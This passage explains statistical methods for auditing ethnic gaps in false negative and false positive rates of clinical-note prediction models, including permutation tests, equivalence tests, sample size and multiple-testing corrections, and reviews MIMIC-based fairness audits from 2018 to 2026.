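The corresponding p-value is about 0.3, so if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise in about 30% of samples. The gap would be significant only if the model missed at most 3 or at least 13 of the 21 Asian deaths. Missing 12 would give an FNR of 0.57, against 0.40 for White patients, and the gap would still not be significant. Chen and colleagues describe the z-test for gaps but recommend other methods when samples are small.

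### Resampling patients and shuffling labels

The formulas above assume that each patient contributes one independent prediction. This is often false for clinical notes, because a model may score every note separately or a patient may have several admissions. If a model is wrong on one note about a patient, it will probably be wrong on the next one too, so forty notes about one patient carry much less information than one note about each of forty patients.

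A bootstrap can handle this if it resamples patients and not notes:

1. From each ethnic group, draw as many test patients as the group contains, with replacement. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all of the notes and predictions that belong to each drawn patient.
3. Calculate the FNR in each group and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the gaps is the 95% interval.

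The same procedure can show whether a new model has a smaller gap than an old one. The auditor applies both models to each resample and records the difference between their gaps. Chen and colleagues give a z-test for this comparison. Because they define a gap by its absolute value, the test has to allow for the two models having gaps in opposite directions.

The bootstrap does not solve the problem of small numbers. When the model misses no one in a group, every resample of that group also has an FNR of zero. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) measured how often different methods find a gap where none exists. They simulated two groups of 200 people in which 80% and 20% had the outcome, and a model that missed 10% of cases in each. Because the true miss rates were equal, a test at the 5% level should find a gap in 5% of samples, but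 a basic form of the bootstrap did so in 10.8%.

They recommend a permutation test instead. For a gap in the FNR of a mortality model, it works as follows:

1. Keep only the patients who died, and calculate the gap.
2. Shuffle the ethnic labels among these patients, leaving their predictions and the size of each group unchanged.
3. Recalculate the gap, and repeat several thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

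To test a gap in the false positive rate, researchers can randomly shuffle the ethnicity labels among patients who survived and recalculate the gap. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. If patients have several predictions each, all of a patient's predictions must get the same shuffled label.

Shuffling the group labels among all patients at once can make the observed gap look more unusual than it is. In the simulation, the first group had about 160 cases and the second about 40, but shuffling everyone gives each group about 100. The standard error of the FNR gap is 0.042 for two groups of 100 cases and 0.053 for groups of 160 and 40, so the shuffled gaps vary too little. This version of the test produced false alarms in 12.2% of samples. Dividing each gap by its estimated standard error, known as studentizing, reduced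 the rate to 4.9%. Shuffling labels only among patients with the same outcome also avoids the problem, because each group keeps its original number of cases. The mistake matters in practice because base rates commonly differ between ethnic groups.

A permutation test can also miss real differences. In a simulation in *FairTree* (2026) with 500 cases, 50 to 250 of them in the smaller group, the test had low power at every group size. The test compared average losses, so the result may not apply directly to false negative rates.

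### Overlapping intervals and non-significant gaps

Two groups' error rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, although readers often take overlap to mean that the groups do not differ. Suppose a model misses 60 of 200 deaths in one group and 80 of 200 in another. The Wilson intervals for the two miss rates are 0.24 to 0.37 and 0.33 to 0.47, which overlap. But the interval for the gap of 0.10 is 0.01 to 0.19, which excludes zero, and the z-test gives a p-value of 0.04.

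Checking whether two intervals overlap is too strict a test of a gap. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here about 0.13. But both rates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once, so the half-width of an interval for the gap itself is closer to the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, about 0.09. Chen and colleagues infer from overlapping intervals that false negative rates do not differ between their ethnic groups, apart from Asian patients. Overlap alone does not support that conclusion, and an interval for each gap would have been a better test.

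A non-significant result does not show that a gap is small. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, describe an audit of simulated patients with 16 diseases. The largest gap between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had so few cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. Roy and colleagues conclude that such an audit cannot distinguish the absence of a gap from a lack of data.

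To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within this margin of zero, the rates are equivalent at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, at 5% each.

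In the example with 21 Asian deaths, the 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.25. With a margin of 0.05, the audit can establish neither a gap nor equivalence. If the true FNR were 0.40 in both groups, an audit would need about 1,640 deaths in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05. With a margin of 0.10, it would need about 410 per group.

An auditor has to set the margin, the largest gap in error rates that counts as acceptable, before seeing the results. If the auditor sees an interval of −0.07 to 0.08 for the gap and then declares 0.08 acceptable, the model is certain to pass, so the test is uninformative.

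### How many patients an audit needs

Sample size calculations can aim for a precise estimate of one group's rate or for a good chance of detecting a gap. For a precise estimate with half-width h, the number of patients with the outcome is approximately

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ h)²

Whittle and colleagues suggest a confidence interval with a total width of 0.1 or less, or ±0.05. For a false negative rate of 0.30, a 95% interval that narrow requires 323 deaths. At a mortality of 14.2%, the test set would need about 2,300 Asian patients, roughly four times as many as the whole dataset contains. If only a quarter of patients are used for testing, the hospital needs records for about 9,100 Asian patients. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many deaths.

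For detecting a gap, the usual aim is 80% power, which is an 80% chance that the test will be significant if the gap exists. With n₁ and n₂ patients with the outcome in the two groups, the smallest gap an audit can detect with this power is approximately

2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The table applies this to a test quarter of the intensive-care data, comparing each group with White patients (616 deaths and 3,979 survivors). It assumes an FNR of about 0.40 and an FPR of about 0.10.

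| Group | Deaths | Survivors | Smallest detectable FNR gap | Smallest detectable FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 125 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Hispanic | 21 | 187 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Black | 63 | 518 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Other | 173 | 767 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An audit of this size could detect fairly small gaps in the false positive rate but only very large gaps in the false negative rate, which here measures missed deaths. If it found a significant gap in false positives and none in false negatives, a reader might wrongly conclude that only the false positive rate differs between ethnic groups.

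Roy and colleagues use a similar formula but set both n₁ and n₂ to the number of cases in the smallest group. By their formula, detecting a gap of 0.05 around an FNR of 0.30 takes about 1,320 cases in each group. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every measured gap. In their simulated data, the smallest racial group had about 9 cases, and the largest gap between racial groups averaged 0.274 and was significant for 11 of 16 diseases. The gap between patients with and without secure access to food averaged 0.185 but was significant for all 16 diseases, with 123 cases in the smaller group.

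In a very small group, even the worst possible result is not statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate the minimum group size for comparing the share of people who receive each decision. If a model predicts "negative" for 90% of the population, a group in which everyone is predicted negative needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. The same reasoning applies to missed cases. If a model misses 40% of deaths overall, it could miss all four deaths in a group and chance would still be a plausible explanation.

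Recent research suggests that many audits lack adequate statistical power, especially when they combine ethnicity with sex, age or other attributes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies groups in which equally accurate models disagree about individual patients. In its clinical data, 75% of groups defined by one attribute were large enough for adequate power. This fell to 31.3% for combinations of two attributes and to zero for combinations of three. In its simulations, Wald tests were very inaccurate in small groups and became more accurate at about 200 patients. These figures are for disagreement between models. Tests for FNR gaps may need even larger groups, because they depend on the number of patients who have the outcome.

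A sample that is large enough overall can still include too few patients from some ethnic groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a model for acute kidney injury for which a standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. This minimum is for developing a model, but an auditor who planned only for overall precision would have the same problem.

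### Several groups and many tasks

Comparing every pair of five ethnic groups takes ten tests. If all five groups had the same true error rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 40%. The tests are not independent, because each group appears in four pairs, but the chance is still far above 5%.

Tukey's range test corrects for comparing many pairs of groups by using the size that the biggest difference among them would reach by chance. With five groups and plenty of data, two rates must differ by about 2.73 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. The standard version assumes that all the rates vary by chance to the same extent. This is a poor assumption when one rate comes from 21 deaths and another from 616, so each pair needs its own standard error.

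The number of tests grows quickly when a model predicts many outcomes. An audit of 26 outcomes that compares Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with White patients on both the FNR and the FPR involves 156 tests. If there were no true gaps, about eight would still be significant at the 5% level.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the gaps that an audit reports as significant:

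1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that gap and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045, and four values above 0.2. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the first six are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so four gaps count as significant. Without a correction, six would. The stricter Bonferroni correction uses a limit of 0.005 (0.05 ÷ 10) for every p-value, which leaves two. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for gaps to investigate further, but Bonferroni is better for an audit in which even one false alarm would be a serious problem.

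The auditor must count every test, including unreported ones. An auditor who tries several thresholds, ways of merging ethnic groups or versions of the model, and reports only the largest gap, is in effect running many tests without correcting for them.

Selecting the largest gap also exaggerates its size. Suppose five groups each have 100 deaths and the model's true FNR is 0.40 in all of them. The measured FNRs will vary by chance, and the highest will exceed the lowest by about 0.11 on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found such an upward bias in all six of the summary measures they examined, including the largest difference and the variance between groups. For the variance, they derived the exact amount:

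expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates

If the true FNR were 0.40 in all five groups in the intensive-care test quarter, the second term would still be 0.0057, which corresponds to a standard deviation between groups of about 0.075. The bias is largest when some groups are small, so an audit that splits patients into finer ethnic categories will tend to find larger gaps even if the true differences are no larger.

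An ordinary bootstrap overstates the variance between groups even more, because the measured rates already contain sampling error and resampling the patients adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance did not contain the true value, zero, in any of 1,000 simulations. Subtracting the sampling error once did not help. Subtracting it twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling, gave intervals that contained zero in more than 99% of simulations. Few audits compare 100 ethnic groups, so the failure would usually be less extreme, but combinations of ethnicity, sex and age can approach that number.

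An auditor with enough data can find the largest gap in one half of the test patients and measure it in the other half, so that picking the largest gap doesn't inflate the estimate. But with 21 deaths in a group, each half would have only about ten, and it is probably better to report every gap with its interval.

### Test patients, training patients and random seeds

The methods so far estimate how a fixed model's error rates would vary across different test patients. A gap can also change if developers retrain the model on different patients or with a different random seed. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order in which a neural network processes the training data.

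| What changes | Question | How to measure the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | Would this model have the same gap among other patients of this kind? | Resample the test patients |
| Training patients | Would a model trained on other patients have the same gap? | Retrain on resampled training patients |
| Random seed | Would the same code and data produce the same gap again? | Retrain with other seeds |

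A hospital about to use one particular model mainly needs to answer the first question, while a researcher who claims that a type of model has an ethnic gap needs to answer all three. Language models that generate text can also add variation, because the same prompt may produce different answers on different runs.

Cross-validation mixes these sources. In the five-fold version, researchers divide the patients into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and rotate until every part has been the test set. Any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their patients, so the five results are related. An interval calculated from their spread as if they were independent can be too narrow.

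Repeated random splits can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Chen and colleagues averaged some of their results over 50 splits, each holding out at least 20% of patients. With 83 Asian deaths in total, a 20% test set has about 17. If the true false negative rate is 0.40, the measured rate will vary between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Dividing this by √50, as if the splits were independent, gives an interval of about ±0.03. But all 50 splits reuse the same 83 deaths, and even 83 independent deaths would give an interval of about ±0.11. With 5,000 splits, the calculated interval would shrink to ±0.003 without any new patients. This interval measures the precision of the average over splits of this dataset, not how well the result would hold for other patients.

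Cross-validation is still useful for small groups if each patient counts only once. Researchers can combine the predictions from the five test parts, calculate one false negative rate per group and resample the patients. In the intensive-care data, this would increase the number of deaths among Asian patients available for analysis from 21 to 83 and lower the smallest detectable gap with White patients from 0.30 to about 0.15. The result would describe the average of five models and would still leave out some of the variation from training.

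In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) took a BERT model already trained on clinical text and trained it further on notes from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital and 25 medical conditions. They repeated this training with 1,000 pairs of seeds, where one seed set the order of the training data and the other set the model's initial parameters. For each pair, they calculated the AUC overall and in each group, but they did not measure FNR or FPR.

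Each group's AUC varied widely between random seeds, and varied most for the smaller groups. This remained true among the seeds whose overall AUC was within 0.01 of the best on the validation patients, a separate set used to choose between models. Two researchers could therefore follow the same procedure, obtain similarly accurate models and report quite different gaps.

Amir and colleagues then checked whether a developer could get a fairer model by choosing a seed with small gaps. In most tasks, a seed's gaps among the validation patients correlated very weakly or not at all with its gaps among the test patients. A seed that looks fair on one set of patients is therefore unlikely to be fairer than other seeds on another set.

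Small test groups explain much of the variation. The test set for predicting death had 1,860 White, 226 Black, 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian patients. If about 13% of them died, as in the similar sample of Zhang and colleagues, only six or seven of the Asian patients died. Changing the prediction for one of those six or seven would move the group's false negative rate by about 0.15. When Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, the results varied about as much for White patients as for the others. The greater instability for minority patients is therefore not evidence that the model learned less about them.

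Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on census data 50 times with both the initial parameters and the order of the training data varying, 50 times with only the initial parameters varying, and 50 times with only the data order varying. The gap in error rates between men and women varied widely whenever the data order changed, and very little when it was fixed. They attribute this to less stable predictions for under-represented groups. Small test samples are a separate explanation, and both could apply to clinical notes, where minority groups are often small in both the training and test data.

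To include all three sources of variation in one interval, researchers can resample the training patients, train a model with a new seed, resample the test patients, calculate the gap, and repeat this a few hundred times. The training and test patients must stay separate throughout. This takes little computation for a logistic regression on word counts but a lot for a large neural network. Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of the seed with less computation by recording the gap after each pass through the training data in a single run. In their experiments, the gap varied about as much between passes as between separate runs, but they did not test this on clinical notes.

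## Audits of models trained on intensive-care and psychiatric notes

Three audits published between 2018 and 2020 measured ethnic gaps in models trained on clinical notes. All three used the MIMIC-III notes from Boston, and one added notes from a psychiatric hospital. The models are now old, and newer audits support only some of the results.

### Deaths in intensive care (2018)

Chen and colleagues first compared the overall error rate of their word-count model across five ethnic groups. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages could all be equal, gave a p-value below 0.001. The "Other" group had the highest error rate and Hispanic patients had the lowest, although White patients were by far the largest group.

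Most of the differences disappeared when the errors were split by type in an appendix. The confidence intervals for the false negative rate (FNR) overlapped for every group except Asian patients, and most of those for the false positive rate (FPR) overlapped too.

The two results are compatible because the overall error rate also depends on how many patients die. If p is the death rate in a group, then

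overall error = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR

If the model missed 60% of deaths and wrongly flagged 3% of survivors in every group, the FNR and FPR would be equal across groups, but the overall error would not. It would be 13.5% in the "Other" group, where 18.4% of patients died, and 8.9% among Hispanic patients, where 10.3% died. The FNR intervals are also much wider because they depend only on the deaths, so they overlap more easily.

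Death rates do not fully explain the differences in error rates. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%), which in this example would make their overall error rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe the actual error rates as very different. Deaths among Hispanic patients may have been easier to predict from the notes, or the difference may be partly chance. An error rate of 9% among 832 Hispanic patients has a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points, and the published intervals may be too narrow because they come from five cross-validation folds.

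Asian patients had a high FPR and a low FNR, so the model tended to flag them whether or not they died. Their death rate of 14.2% is too close to the White rate of 13.4% to explain this. Chen and colleagues withheld the ethnicity field, so any real shift in the scores must come from the words in the notes. Words about cancer are one possible source. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, studied the same patients and found that cancer was most prominent in the notes of Asian patients, with a topic score of 0.036, compared with 0.021 for White patients and 0.015 for Black and Hispanic patients. If words like "metastatic" raise the predicted risk, they raise it for cancer patients who survive as well as for those who die. But chance is an equally good explanation, since a test set of a quarter of the data contains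 only about 21 deaths among Asian patients.

### Errors by medical topic

Chen and colleagues also looked for the medical problems on which error rates differed most between groups. They divided the text into 50 topics with a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together. For each topic, they calculated every group's overall error rate, weighting each patient in proportion to the share of their notes on that topic.

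| Topic | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 18.5% |
| Lymphoma and bone marrow transplants | 34.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Arteries and aneurysms | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Bowel and abdominal surgery | 16.6% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 26.8% | 13.2% |
| Pacemakers | 8.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 13.8% | 10.1% |

The ranking of ethnic groups by error varies by topic. Hispanic patients have the lowest error on cancer and the highest on lymphoma, while Black patients have the second-highest on cancer and the lowest on lymphoma. Only the "Other" group consistently has one of the highest errors.

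These figures probably exaggerate the differences. The first four topics in the table are among the five, out of 50, that vary most between groups, so chance has probably widened their gaps. The pacemaker topic is among the five that vary least. The samples are also tiny. If the topic scores above are average shares of the text, the notes of all 832 Hispanic patients contain only about 12 patients' worth of text on cancer.

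When Chen and colleagues trained the model on more patients, the overall error fell in every group and appeared to level off, and some of the differences between groups narrowed. For cancer patients, they estimated that more data would not reduce the error, and they recommended adding other information, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. In preliminary tests across their experiments, training a separate model for each group increased the errors because each model had data from fewer people.

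A later experiment suggests that the source of the extra data matters. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes, procedures and laboratory measurements in MIMIC-IV, and treated urgent, elective and emergency admissions as three separate data sources. Combining sources changed performance inconsistently across racial groups. In one case, performance for Hispanic patients fell by more than it rose for any other group. The 2018 advice was to collect more patients of the same kind, which these results do not contradict. However, a hospital that adds data from elsewhere cannot assume that the gaps between groups will shrink.

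### Psychiatric readmission (2019)

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi applied the same approach to a second hospital. They used 4,214 notes on 3,202 patients who stayed at a New England psychiatric hospital between 2011 and 2015 to predict which patients would return within 30 days. For comparison, they again predicted deaths among the 25,879 intensive-care patients. Both models were logistic regressions on the 5,000 most frequent words, tested on 50 random splits of the data. The intensive-care model reached an AUC of 0.84 from the notes alone and 0.85 with age, race, gender and insurance type added.

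Black patients had the highest overall error for psychiatric readmission, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant. With so few patients, this is weak evidence that the error was similar across groups. The audit also measured only overall error, so it could not detect gaps in the FNR and FPR that cancel each other out. Such gaps are plausible because the notes differed by race. Notes on White patients had more text about anxiety and chronic pain, and notes on Black, Hispanic and Asian patients had more about psychosis. A model that associates psychosis with readmission would give Black, Hispanic and Asian patients higher scores, leading to more false positives and fewer false negatives.

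Error rates differed significantly by insurance type in both settings. Predictions of death in intensive care had a higher error rate for patients with public insurance, while predictions of psychiatric readmission had a higher error rate for patients with private insurance.

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi suggest that notes capture the outcome better for patients who use a care setting more regularly, which they take to be publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. This does not fit their results, because those groups had the higher error rates. Base rates are a simpler explanation, since publicly insured patients died more often and privately insured patients returned to the psychiatric hospital more often. By the formula above, the overall error rises with the base rate whenever the FNR is higher than the FPR, which is usual when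 the outcome is uncommon. The reversal may therefore reflect which group has the outcome more often in each setting, rather than any difference in how well the model predicts from the notes.

A more recent psychiatric audit, *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), also found no consistent racial disadvantage. It tested large language models on four screening tasks, including anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Accuracy depended on the model, but neither White nor non-White participants did worse across all the tasks. Combining all non-White participants into one group could hide differences between Black, Hispanic and Asian participants.

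### A clinical BERT on 57 tasks (2020)

Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model on the MIMIC-III notes and tested it on 57 prediction tasks. One was death in hospital. The other 56 came from 28 diagnosis tasks (25 groups of diseases, plus "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease"), each done once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. The diagnosis labels came from billing codes, which the hospital assigns after the stay. For each task, the team resampled the test patients 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for every gap between patient groups.

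Each ethnic group's gap is the difference between its result and whichever other group's result is furthest from it. Suppose the model finds 60% of cases in White patients, 58% in Black patients, 50% in Hispanic patients and 75% in Asian patients. The Asian result is the furthest from each of the other three, so the White gap is −15 percentage points and counts against White patients, even though the model finds a larger share of cases in them than in Black or Hispanic patients. One unusual result in a small group can therefore produce gaps in every row of the table below.

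The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The corrected columns use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to allow for the number of tests.

| Group | FNR lower / higher | FPR lower / higher | FNR lower / higher, corrected | FPR lower / higher, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 / 1 | 2 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 7 |
| Black | 1 / 4 | 2 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 7 |
| Hispanic | 0 / 7 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 16 / 0 |
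| Asian | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Other | 0 / 10 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 5 / 0 |

If the comparison group were fixed and there were no true gaps, about three of the 57 tasks would show a significant gap by chance. Comparing against the group whose rate differs most in each task raises that number, and it is unclear whether the correction accounts for this. The four false negative rate gaps for White patients and the five for Black patients are therefore close to what chance could produce.

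The results for Hispanic patients are harder to dismiss because they are all consistent with one another. The model missed cases more often among Hispanic patients in seven tasks and raised false alarms less often in 20. It also flagged them less often in 18 tasks and more often in none. This pattern suggests that Hispanic patients received lower scores overall. Lower base rates, sparser notes or fewer recorded diagnoses could explain this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Hispanic and Black patients may use the health system less, which would leave less information about them. The task counts somewhat overstate the evidence because the same condition can count twice and the test patients overlap.

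Models that read X-rays show a similar pattern, so it is not specific to text. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared the error rates of 117 chest X-ray models across four racial groups, using images from the same Boston hospital. In 60 of the models, one group had both the lowest FPR and the highest FNR, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of Hispanic patients' images and 28% of White patients' images.

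Most of the gaps in both FPR and FNR went against Black patients. If this happened within a single task, it would suggest that the model was worse at separating cases from non-cases among Black patients. But the five tasks with an FNR gap may not be among the eleven with an FPR gap. The model also flagged Black patients more often in 13 of the 18 tasks where flag rates differed significantly. Black patients' base rates could be higher in some tasks, producing extra false alarms, and lower in others, producing extra missed cases. Kidney disease is probably an example of the first, because Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi found far more text about kidney problems in Black patients' notes (a topic score of 0.061) than in White patients' (0.015). An auditor would need both error rates and the AUC for each task to tell these explanations apart.

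Zhang and colleagues' results for ethnicity only weakly support their conclusion that performance gaps often favour the majority group. White patients had a lower false negative rate in only three tasks, and none of these differences remained significant after correction. They had a higher false positive rate in ten tasks.

### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove information about ethnicity from the model through adversarial debiasing. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to predict the patient's group from BERT's output, and reversed its learning signal before passing it to BERT. This pushes BERT to remove any trace of ethnicity that the discriminator learns to use. They did this while training BERT on the notes, before applying it to any of the 57 tasks, because they hoped to release a model that others could use for any purpose.

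Across all five ethnic groups, the debiased model had more FNR gaps that were significant after correction than the original model (28 versus 25), but fewer such FPR gaps (31 versus 45). Most of the FPR decrease was in gaps for Hispanic patients, which fell from 16 to 7. The published table appears to swap the headings for corrected and uncorrected results, so these counts follow the baseline figures given elsewhere in the paper. The direction of some gaps also changed. Before correction, the original model had a lower FNR for Black patients in one of the five tasks with a significant gap, and the debiased model had a lower FNR for them in five of seven. This change may not be an effect of debiasing, since Amir and colleagues found that gaps in a similar model changed when they retrained it with another random seed.

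The results for gender help explain why the method fell short. After debiasing, a new classifier could still predict a patient's gender from BERT's output with an AUC of 0.87, down from 0.92. Zhang and colleagues suspect the discriminator was too weak for a model as large as BERT. Removing all information about ethnicity from the output would create another problem, because the model would then flag every group equally often and miss more cases of a disease in the group where the disease is more common.

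A later method tries to reduce the gaps while training the model for a particular task. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines MIMIC-III notes with demographic data and structured data such as laboratory results, for 33,721 patients. The method gives more weight to whichever type of data produces more equal errors across groups. It measures inequality using the squared difference between each group's overall error rate and the rate for all patients. Because this measure does not separate false positives from false negatives, it can miss a large gap in the FNR.

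### Newer audits on MIMIC-IV and other notes

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues come closest to repeating the early audits on new data. They used notes to predict who would later be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, with 291 test patients from MIMIC-IV and 712 from a private collection at another US hospital. They matched each patient with diabetes to one without it of similar age, gender and race. Diabetes is therefore about equally common in every racial group in the test data, so different base rates there cannot explain the gaps between groups.

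Chaturvedi and colleagues also found that the date of a billing code can be unreliable. For 44% of 5,207 patients with diabetes in MIMIC-IV, the date of the code did not match the first mention of the diagnosis in the notes. They used a language model to find the earlier mentions and removed any notes written after them. Otherwise, the prediction model could have predicted a diagnosis from notes in which a doctor had already recorded it.

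The table gives the gap in false negative rate (FNR) between each group and all other patients. A positive number means the model misses a larger share of cases in that group. HiTGNN is a neural network that represents the order of events in the notes, and CLSTM is a simpler network that uses the medical concepts in each note. REVEAL combines two language models, one of which checks the other's reasoning. The last column gives results for a small Llama model that the researchers trained further on this task.

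| Data and group | HiTGNN | CLSTM | REVEAL | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, Asian | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.32 |
| MIMIC-IV, Black | −0.05 | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| MIMIC-IV, Hispanic | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| MIMIC-IV, White | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Private hospital, Black | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Private hospital, Hispanic | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
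| Private hospital, White | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Three of the four models missed far more cases among Asian patients than among others, the reverse of the 2018 pattern. HiTGNN also flagged Asian patients less often, by 34 percentage points. If half of the Asian test patients had diabetes, as the matching was meant to ensure, their FPR must also have been about 0.31 lower, which means their scores were lower whether or not they had diabetes. HiTGNN's AUC for Asian patients was 0.50, so its scores were no better than guessing at separating those with diabetes from those without.

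These gaps are large but very uncertain. Asian patients were a small minority of the 291 patients, and Chaturvedi and colleagues give no intervals for the gaps. The three models with large gaps were tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent evidence. The 2018 and 2025 results could both be real because they concern different outcomes, but with so few patients, it is more likely that at least one is mostly chance.

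Results from the private hospital partly support the pattern for Hispanic patients. HiTGNN and CLSTM missed a larger share of cases among Hispanic patients there and flagged them less often, by 12 and 11 percentage points. The two systems based on language models had almost no gap in false negative rates, and the MIMIC-IV results for Hispanic patients are mixed. All four models missed a smaller share of cases among Black patients, the largest group at the private hospital. Black patients were also flagged more often, which fits the extra false alarms in the 2020 audit but not the extra missed cases.

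Two audits of newer intensive-care models also found a lower FNR for Black patients than for White patients. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from structured data. After they adjusted the model on a sample with equal numbers from each demographic group, the FNR was 0.20 for Black patients and 0.25 for White patients. Only 41 Black patients in the test set died, so the interval for the 0.05 gap, by Newcombe's method, runs from −0.09 to 0.16. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports FNRs of 0.19 for Black patients and 0.25 for White patients with a language model.

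The high error in the "Other" group has also reappeared. The language model missed 34% of this group's deaths. In Al Noman and colleagues' data, 17% of the group died, compared with 10% of White patients, and the FPR was 0.28, compared with 0.21. The higher death rate would tend to raise the FPR.

Both audits also show that a smaller gap can be misleading. Case-based prompting cut the FNR gap between Black and White patients from 0.058 to 0.005, but only because it missed more deaths among Black patients. Their FNR rose from 0.193 to 0.248, while the White rate barely changed. The same method did help the "Other" group, lowering its FNR from 0.336 to 0.275. Al Noman and colleagues tested reweighting, which gives some patients more influence during training. It brought the FPR close to zero in every ethnic group, but the reweighted model found only about 15–45% of deaths, compared with roughly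 70–96% for the original model and the other methods.

Models that predict poorly can also have small gaps in error rates between groups. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with conventional models on data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV. GPT-4 was the fairest on measures that included the average gap in false positive and true positive rates, but the language models predicted less well than the conventional ones. A model that flags patients at random has no gap on this measure, so a small gap is weak evidence of fairness unless the models being compared are similarly accurate.

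Some recent audits find only modest differences. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports false negative rates for readmission in MIMIC-IV that differ by 0.034 between racial groups. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, which tested whether radiology reports improve the prediction of death within 30 days, found AUCs between 0.88 and 0.91 across racial groups. Calibration was less even, with the average predicted risk off by more than 2 percentage points for Black patients and by 3 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race.

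Error rates can also differ by ethnicity when a program only extracts facts from the text. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* found that the false negative and false positive rates for extracting a patient's main diagnosis were both associated with race (p = 0.001 for each), as was the false negative rate for substance use (p = 0.02). A prediction model that relies on such extracted facts could inherit these errors.

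### The limits of one hospital's data

Researchers can repeat and correct each other's work on the MIMIC databases and test a remedy on the same patients. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and overlap in time. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, four years before MIMIC-III ends, so some patients are probably in both.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that the MIMIC-IV note collection has 331,793 notes from 145,915 patients. The public collection includes discharge summaries and radiology reports, but not the nursing and physician notes from the first 48 hours that the early audits used to predict death. Nobody can therefore repeat those audits exactly on MIMIC-IV.

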